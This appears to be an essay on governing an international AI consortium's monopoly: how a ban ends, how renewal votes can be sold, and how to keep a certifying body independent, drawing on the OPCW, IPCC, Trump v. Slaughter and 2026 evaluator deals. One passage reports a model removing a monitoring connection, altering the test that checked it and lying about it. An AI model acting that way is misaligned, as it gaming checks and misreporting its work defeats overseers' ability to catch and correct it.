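The dispute has stopped much of the enforcement. The committee meant to oversee the restored sanctions had not met in the year since its revival, according to Arab News (*UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). The Security Council also needed consensus to appoint a panel of experts to report violations, but diplomats told The National that China and Russia had rejected eight candidates (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026).

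On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the mandate of the panel monitoring UN sanctions on Iran (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). Eleven of the Security Council's 15 members had voted for it. Britain's ambassador said the veto left the sanctions themselves fully in force. Russia and China could block the panel's extension but not the sanctions, which needed no renewal. Russia had ended expert monitoring of sanctions on North Korea the same way in March 2024.

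An AI agreement that sets different defaults for its ban and its inspections could leave states with a ban that nobody monitors. The founders should let inspections continue for as long as the ban does, and for some time after it ends.

### Forcing an opening and selling consent

If the monopoly must be renewed to continue, a state that wants to end it can refuse to renew it without showing that opening development is safe. The other members may not have time to negotiate a replacement agreement before the ban expires.

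Withdrawal can have a similar effect when the ban has no expiry date. A state that leaves may start training, and the remaining members may decide that their restraint no longer achieves much. The United States could not leave without changing other countries' plans, though a country with few chips could.

A large contributor could also stay in the agreement but stop paying. If one member funded half of the inspectorate and withdrew its money, the ban would still formally apply, but inspectors might be unable to check the largest data centres. The founders could require each member to pay several years of inspection costs in advance. They could also set up a reserve fund to keep inspections going while the members argued.

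A state can use any of these threats to demand payment. Suppose that five of the nine members each expect to gain $10 billion from another term of exclusivity, which would cost each of the other four $2 billion. If renewal needs six votes, the five supporters need only one opponent's vote, and the four opponents compete to sell theirs. The price should fall towards $2 billion. If renewal needs all nine votes, the opponents don't have to compete. Once three of them had accepted $2 billion each, the last could demand almost all of the supporters' remaining $44 billion gain.

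Paying a country for the industry it gives up can be fair. But a bought vote is no evidence about safety, so the majorities in the earlier table no longer protect anyone. The founders could set compensation in advance and require members to publish any other deal made before a vote.

A worried member can also gain influence over how others carry out an agreement by threatening to end it. Galbraith argues that governments are more willing to accept a restriction if they know how they can end it, because a reverse veto makes them wary of agreeing. States may therefore accept an AI agreement only if it is easy to end. But strong supporters of the ban might prefer no agreement to one that a single state could end, since they would have shared their chips and research for protection that might last only weeks.

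### Majorities that change over time

The members could make exclusivity easier to end over time. In the nine-state consortium, opening might require seven votes for the first four years, six for the next four and five after that.

This schedule suits founders who expect the danger of permanent control to grow. If they put *q* at 1 per cent in the early years and 10 per cent later, and consider the two disasters equally bad, their threshold falls from 99 to 90 per cent. By the earlier table, that lowers the number of votes required from seven to six. But the full reduction from seven to five raises the risk of opening wrongly from 0.03 to 2.0 per cent.

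Founders could go further and require a growing majority to renew the monopoly. Once renewal needed six votes, four states could end the monopoly by refusing to renew it, so disagreement would favour opening. The default would therefore shift gradually from keeping the monopoly closed to ending it, without a single date on which all the rules change.

The weakness of lowering the threshold over time is that a side has less reason to compromise if it expects the rules to move in its favor. If six states wanted to end the monopoly in the fourth year, they would need a seventh vote, but they could wait a few months and win with six. Their opponents might use those months to secure promises they could not get later, which would at least give both sides something to negotiate about.

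### Short renewals

In 2001, the Security Council limited some sanctions against Liberia to one year and said it would take Liberia's compliance into account when deciding whether to extend them. Short terms force governments to reconsider the evidence, and no state has to trust the others to end the measure years later.

Frequent renewals create more opportunities for failure. If each renewal has a 5 per cent chance of failing because of a quarrel unrelated to AI, the chance of at least one failure in a decade is 40 per cent with annual renewals and 23 per cent with renewals every two years.

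Frequent votes on whether to open create a similar problem even when the ban continues by default. If AI stays unsafe for ten years and members vote each year on fresh, independent evidence, a simple majority has an 18 per cent chance of opening at least once by mistake. If six members must vote to open, the chance is 3 per cent. One mistaken opening may make the later votes pointless, so an agreement with frequent votes needs a larger majority than one with rare votes.

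A temporary extension could keep the ban from ending because of an accident of timing. If renewal failed, the ban could continue for six months while the panel answered the objections, and the members would then decide by simple majority. The founders would still have to specify what happened in a tie. They should also allow only one extension, because repeated extensions could make the ban permanent, as could setting no time limit.

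### Trial openings

The Security Council has also tried relaxing sanctions reversibly. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Resolution 943 of 1994 suspended certain sanctions for 100 days once international mediators had made the required certifications. The suspension could end within five days if the Secretary-General made certain findings.

An AI consortium could license one outside laboratory for 100 days and require it to train on computers that inspectors could shut down. The laboratory could not release the model or move the weights elsewhere. Unless members voted to continue, the trial would end and the ban on outside development would apply again. If they disagreed, they would still have gained evidence about how a laboratory outside the consortium behaved.

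Members need less confidence that opening is safe to approve a supervised trial than to approve a full opening. Suppose a full opening would do 99 times as much harm if it came too early as if it came too late. Members would then need to be 99 per cent confident before approving it. If supervision cut the possible harm to a tenth and the benefits to a half, the ratio would fall to about 20 and the required confidence to about 95 per cent. This advantage would disappear if someone stole the model weights or if staff learned techniques they could use elsewhere, because members could not reverse either by voting to end the trial.

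Galbraith identifies three choices in any rule that lets someone outside the council end a resolution: who can act, what they must believe or show, and how long the change takes. A trial licence involves the same choices. A single member with the power to stop a trial might use it to protect its profits. Galbraith considers the snapback's low threshold worthwhile for the Iran agreement but recommends higher thresholds in most other cases. The consortium might let its chief inspector halt training immediately and require three members to confirm the halt within a week.

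A delay between an objection and the return of the ban could encourage the work the ban is meant to stop. Galbraith gives the example of an authorisation to use force that ends 60 days after somebody objects, which could lead the armies involved to fight harder before it expires. A laboratory with 30 days' notice might similarly rush to finish its training run. Any agreement that can restore the ban should therefore stop large training runs on the day of the objection, even if the legal dispute takes longer. The founders should also name the judges who will rule on a disputed objection, since Iran's creditors, suppliers and neighbours now face two groups of permanent members with opposite views of the law.

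### Evidence that would settle the choice

The most useful evidence would show whether governments can restore the monopoly after ending it. Inspectors could test this in unannounced exercises where they have to find a hidden training run, stop it and account for every copy of the model. Repeated success would suggest that ending the monopoly too early would do less harm, which would strengthen the case for letting it expire unless members renew it. If inspectors regularly failed to account for every copy, the monopoly should continue when members disagree.

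Members would also need to know whether they still controlled the consortium. They could check whether its director obeyed an order to shut down a data centre, whether auditors could publish criticism, and whether one government had begun to use the models without the others' consent. A failed check would mean that *q* was higher than the founders had assumed. Members would have to make these checks early, because a consortium that could defy them could also ignore an expiry date.

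The consortium could test whether the voters' judgements were independent by giving each member's experts sealed records of old models whose later behaviour was known, and counting how often the experts made the same mistake. If they shared nearly all their errors, requiring a larger majority would do little to prevent the monopoly from ending too early, and members would need different tests or different experts.

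Renewal votes would provide evidence of whether states were using their consent to bargain. Regular votes would be working as intended if states changed their positions after new safety results. But if states changed them after receiving cheaper chips or a larger share of the profits, the founders would have reason to hold these votes less often and require fewer states' consent.

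## Whether a certifying body can be kept independent

Every default rule relies on findings about what AI systems can do and whether inspections work. The consortium and the companies it excludes would both benefit from influencing those findings. The certifying body could therefore be captured, meaning that it would serve the interests of those it should be judging.

If founders can keep an expert body from being captured, they can safely give it real power over the end of the monopoly. If they can't, a vote of governments may be better, because governments' interests are at least easier to see. A fixed end date would require no certifier, so there would be nobody to influence.

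### Who gains from capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Companies usually win because each has a lot at stake, while the public's losses are spread over many people. Suppose the monopoly earns its nine owners an extra $9 billion a year and costs everyone else $16 billion in higher prices and lost research. Each owner gains $1 billion on average, enough to pay for many lawyers and experts. Eight billion people lose an average of $2 each, so hardly any of them would spend a day contesting it.

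This theory predicts that a certifying body will tend to delay certifying the end of the monopoly, because the consortium is in the position of the established company. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition regulator, has a similar worry about today's AI companies. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that he is "deeply suspicious" of those that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new rules, which could look like "moat digging".

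But the companies excluded from the monopoly would also be few and rich, and the danger of ending it too early would be spread across many people, as its cost is. The certifying body would therefore face organised pressure both to keep the monopoly and to end it.

| Route of capture | Towards delay | Towards haste |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | States that profit from the monopoly choose very cautious experts | States whose companies want to enter choose bold ones |
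| Budgets | Members refuse to fund the tests that might support opening | A large contributor withholds money until the body certifies |
| Information | The consortium sends its worst results first | A member eager to open hides a failed inspection |
| Future jobs | Experts hope to work for the consortium | Experts hope to work for its new competitors |
| Shared outlook | Former consortium staff trust only the consortium's methods | Experts from excluded companies underestimate the risks of entry |

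These pressures might not cancel out. The consortium would have the most control over information, but outside companies would have the most new jobs to offer, so the balance could shift toward the companies as experts neared the end of their terms.

A shared outlook is the hardest problem because even honest experts can have one. Experts who all trained at the consortium might sincerely believe that its practices are the only safe ones, and disclosing their shares and consulting fees would not reveal this.

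### A director dismissed in mid-term

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and monitors the destruction of chemical weapons. Member states reappointed its first Director-General, José Bustani of Brazil, by acclamation, and he began a second four-year term in May 2001. Within a year, the United States was trying to remove him.

*Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that the American government accused Bustani of financial mismanagement and of offering inspectors for Iraq despite member states' objections. The OPCW was carrying out only 55 per cent of its planned inspections that year. Bustani blamed an inadequate budget, which he said the United States had imposed. The United States paid 22 per cent of that budget, and an OPCW official said it had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest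 of its dues if Bustani stayed.

In March 2002 an American motion of no confidence in Bustani won 17 votes in the 41-member Executive Council, short of the two thirds of all members it needed. The United States then called a special session of the member states. After the 24 hours the rules set aside for seeking consensus, the states held a roll-call vote, according to OPCW (2002). Forty-eight voted to dismiss Bustani, seven voted against and 43 abstained. Only 113 of the 145 members attended, and 15 of those could not vote because they owed too much in dues, the Sun Journal reports.

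The result depended on how the rules treated abstentions and absences.

| Possible rule for dismissal | Votes needed | Were 48 votes enough? |
|---|---:|---|
| Two thirds of those voting for or against (the actual rule) | 37 of 55 | Yes |
| Two thirds of those present with voting rights | 66 of 98 | No |
| Two thirds of all member states | 97 of 145 | No |

A third of the members were therefore able to dismiss the organisation's head. If the rule had counted all members, a state that wanted neither to defend Bustani nor to offend the United States could have abstained without helping to remove him.

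Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears cases brought by international staff. Its *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, set the dismissal aside. The judges held that a fixed term helps protect the independence of an organisation's head. If those who appoint the head could end the term at any time, officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". Grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after the official had defended himself before an independent and impartial body, and Bustani had received no such hearing.

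He won his remaining salary, less any payments he had received on leaving, and €50,000 in further damages. He did not ask for his job back, and the organisation had replaced him long before the ruling. The OPCW had to pay, not the United States. A similar judgment 15 months later would hardly deter a government that expected billions from an early opening.

Bustani may have been a poor manager, and Washington may have acted for reasons besides his independence. But the Chemical Weapons Convention contained no procedure for removing the Director-General, so states improvised one. An AI agreement should let a tribunal hear the charges before a dismissal takes effect, and suspend the official with pay if the charges are serious.

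### A chair who was not nominated again

Three days before the vote on Bustani, Robert Watson lost the chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. He had led it for about five years and wanted another term, but the United States nominated nobody and backed Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian energy economist. Pachauri won by 76 votes to 49, according to Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002).

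The campaign group NRDC had just published a memo that the oil company ExxonMobil sent to the White House in February 2001. CBS News quotes a question from it: "Can Watson be replaced now, at the request of the U.S.?" NRDC's *Confidential Papers Show Exxon Hand in White House Move* (2002) treats the memo as evidence that the company was behind the decision. The White House denied that ExxonMobil's lobbying had played any part, according to Global Policy Forum. CBS News also quotes a different explanation, that developing countries had put forward a very strong candidate for the first time and deserved a turn.

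The memo proves that ExxonMobil wanted Watson gone, but it doesn't prove that the request changed the US government's position. The United States also couldn't have elected Pachauri by itself, since it had only one vote.

A rule against dismissal would not have helped Watson, because his term had ended. An official who can be reappointed has a reason to please the governments that will make the decision, even if none of them makes a threat. A single long term removes that incentive, though it also forces out people who have done well.

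Replacing the chair did not make the IPCC play down climate change. In 2001 the panel said greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007, under Pachauri, it said "very likely". Hundreds of scientists write the IPCC's reports, so a government gains less by choosing the chair than it would by choosing an official who signed certificates alone.

### Removal at will in the United States

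The FTC's five commissioners had the protection that Bustani lacked. They served seven-year terms, and the law let the president remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

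On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the protection against removal was unconstitutional. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so he must be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him. The court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had upheld the same protection.

When Trump dismissed the two commissioners, one of the five seats was already vacant and the other two commissioners were Republicans. He could have gained a majority by filling the vacancy with the Senate's consent. The dismissals also removed the people most likely to dissent. A rule that lets members publish dissents is of little use if the government can first dismiss the members likely to write them.

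Similar protections at dozens of other agencies now look precarious, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is an exception. On the same day, the court ruled five to four on Trump's attempt to remove one of the bank's governors, Lisa Cook, according to FBT Gibbons' *In Trump v. Slaughter, Supreme Court Issues Landmark Opinion*. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would not have.

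The ruling concerns officers of the American government, so it would not let a president dismiss an official appointed by the members of an international consortium. It would matter if the consortium relied on national regulators, because an American agency that inspected outside laboratories could probably not protect its leaders from dismissal by a president who wanted a favourable report.

Congress can still require a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority for decisions. On a commission with seats for both parties, a supermajority rule would force the president's appointees to win over at least one member of the other party. The Congressional Research Service warns that this may slow an agency or stop it from acting.

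Justice Gorsuch and the dissenters also argued that Congress might never have given these agencies so much power if it had known that the president would control them. To take the power back now, Congress would probably have to override a presidential veto. The founders of an AI consortium could avoid this problem by making the certifying body's powers depend on its safeguards. If a court or a member government disabled the rules on dismissal, the body would lose its authority to certify until states agreed on new rules, and the default rule would apply in the meantime.

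### Whether legal protection changes behaviour

Written safeguards matter only if they affect what officials do. *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (Maggetti 2007) compared 16 Western European regulators and found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (Hanretty and Koop 2013) was more favourable, finding that agencies with more legal independence tended to have more of it in practice.

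Research on central banks suggests that the surrounding legal system matters. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) measured the legal independence of central banks in 72 countries. Industrial countries with more legally independent banks had lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence made no clear difference, but inflation was higher where central bank governors lost their jobs more often.

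Legal protection can also shift political pressure to appointments. In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) examined about 700 senior appointments at more than 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries. People with ties to a governing party were more likely to be appointed when the agency had more legal independence. Perhaps governments that cannot give an agency orders try to appoint people who will do what they want without being told.

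These are correlations, and countries that respect the law may also be the ones that write strong protections. None of the agencies faced a decision as valuable to governments and as hard to reverse as certifying the end of a monopoly. Still, the findings suggest that founders who make experts hard to dismiss should take even more care over who appoints them.

### What each safeguard can do

Staggered terms slow a takeover of the certifying body. Suppose nine experts serve single terms of nine years, with one leaving each year. A government that controlled every appointment would need five years to choose a majority. If three authorities, such as member states, non-members and national academies of science, filled three seats each, none could choose a majority alone. But any authority could leave the body short of experts by refusing to fill its seats, so the agreement should let the other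 two fill a seat that stays empty for 90 days.

To set up this rotation, the founders would have to assign first terms of one to nine years. They should assign them by drawing lots, because otherwise a powerful state could claim the longest terms for its own candidates.

Assured funding protects the certifying body against a member's threat to withhold its contribution, which worked on the OPCW, or at least frightened its members. If the body cost $100 million a year and one state paid 22 per cent, a reserve of $66 million would cover that state's share for three years. The body should own the reserve, since members could otherwise vote to take it back.

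Disclosure helps outsiders notice financial interests but does not remove them. A cooling-off period, in which former members may not work for the consortium or its competitors, makes future jobs there less tempting. Two years on full pay might be enough to keep members from counting on a job offer without ruining anyone's career.

A similar period before appointment would be harder to impose, because requiring experts to have left the consortium five years earlier would exclude almost everyone who understood its current systems. The founders could let recent staff testify but not vote. They could also appoint some voting members from fields such as aviation or nuclear safety, who would know less about AI but be quicker to question habits that insiders took for granted.

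The certifying body should be able to run its own tests as well as read the consortium's results, because direct access to systems guards against selective reporting. Even honest managers may now hold misleading records. OpenAI disclosed that on 6 October 2026 its model GPT-6 Astra, while modifying a program, removed a connection to a monitoring system and altered the test that checked for that connection. The model then gave false answers about what it had done, according to *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu. An expert who looked only at the altered test would have found nothing wrong.

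Published reasons make weak arguments easier to detect, and signed dissents reveal disagreements that a summary might omit. These safeguards work slowly because someone outside the certifying body must read the reasons and be able to act on them.

### The evaluators of 2026

AI companies are now setting up several forms of outside assessment. None of them would decide who may develop frontier AI, but they raise the same questions as a certifying body about who appoints, pays and dismisses the assessors.

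OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would follow the model of the American regulator for brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. In the version that Demis Hassabis proposed in July, independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. AI companies would fund this version, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

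The founding companies disagree about whether the authority should test models itself or leave that to others. According to Huxiu, a body that wrote the rules and ran the tests might favour the companies that created it, while outside testers would still depend on someone else for money, computing power and access. A consortium would do better to give the two tasks to separate organisations, because anyone who wanted a false certificate would then have to influence both. This works only if the organisations have different funders.

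Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss its leaders at will. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) favours independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. That would reduce the president's influence but make it more important who pays the auditors.

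#### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has given six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, offices and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may criticise them publicly. METR cannot see customer data, legal documents or the design of Anthropic's models. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, is on the lowest tier of access, where evaluators need permission to publish.

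Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that, under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should be independent of the company, for example by holding no shares in it and receiving no funding. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will nevertheless pay the consulting company Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that the two already run a joint business group. Accenture would therefore not meet the standard that a group of evaluators argued for in an open letter, which is that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

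OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may request redactions to protect confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised.

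The rule on staff interviews matters because evaluators with excellent access to computers can still learn little from people, and employees may already be wary of talking. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

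The small number of evaluators is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. A company could hide a problem from six people by giving them too much to read.

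In the White House accord of 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and no common rules define what makes an auditor independent.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessors | Who pays | Who can end their work |
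|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Not settled | AI companies | Not settled |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not Anthropic, if its own criteria apply | Anthropic |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI |
| Auditors under the accord | Each company | Probably each company | Each company |
| Amodei's federal agency | The president, probably with the Senate's consent | Probably Congress | The president, probably at will |

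The entries on who can end the work are partly inferred from the fact that the schemes are voluntary. Contracts may restrict early termination, but a company that disliked an evaluator could still decline to renew. METR and Apollo also have a reason to publish unwelcome findings, because they have reputations to protect, though this reason is weaker for an evaluator whose main business is something else.

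### Whom an insulated body answers to

Strong protection can leave a body answering to nobody. The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* argues that voters can hold a president responsible only if the president controls the officials who carry out the law. It adds that agencies free from the president's control often become more obedient to Congress. A certifying body free from government control might similarly come to depend on the consortium, because the consortium would hold the information the body needed.

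If the consortium influenced the first appointments, the safeguards would also protect its allies. They could be removed only for misconduct, and staggered terms would make the damage slow to repair.

These objections are much stronger against a body that decides how much risk the world should accept than against one that reports facts. Voters have good reason to want control over how much risk to accept, but a government that can dismiss the people who measure the risk can also mislead voters about it. The founders could therefore protect the experts' findings and leave the decision about risk to states. They could let states reject a finding by a supermajority if they publish their reasons, but bar them from rewriting it or punishing the experts.

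The body would still have to account for its predictions. Every three years, reviewers with no role in the certification could compare them with what had happened. A record of bad predictions would justify changing the body's methods or no longer relying on it. But it should not be grounds for dismissing the body's experts, who would then learn to make only predictions that nobody could check.

### Tests of independence

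Before anyone founds a consortium, researchers could look for capture among the evaluators of 2026 by recording how often companies renewed their contracts after damaging reports and after favourable ones. If critical evaluators regularly lost access, promises of independence would deserve little trust. But with only a handful of evaluators, a clear pattern might take years to appear, and some contracts would end for reasons unrelated to the reports.

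Redactions would provide evidence sooner. Someone with full access who is paid by neither side could check whether the redacted passages contained trade secrets. If companies had mostly removed facts that made their models look dangerous, a consortium's certifying body should not let the consortium edit its reports at all.

Researchers could detect a shared outlook by using the sealed records of old models again to compare the judgements of people who had worked for the developer with those of people who had not. If the former employees were more accurate, their experience would be useful on the certifying body. If they only trusted their old employer's methods more, founders would have reason to keep them in a minority.

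Observers could then run similar checks on a certifying body during the monopoly, comparing each expert's findings with the interests of whoever appointed that expert. If the two matched in nearly every dispute, the body would be repeating the governments' disagreement in technical language, and an open vote would be more honest. If experts often ruled against the interests of whoever appointed them and kept their posts, governments could rely on them with more confidence.
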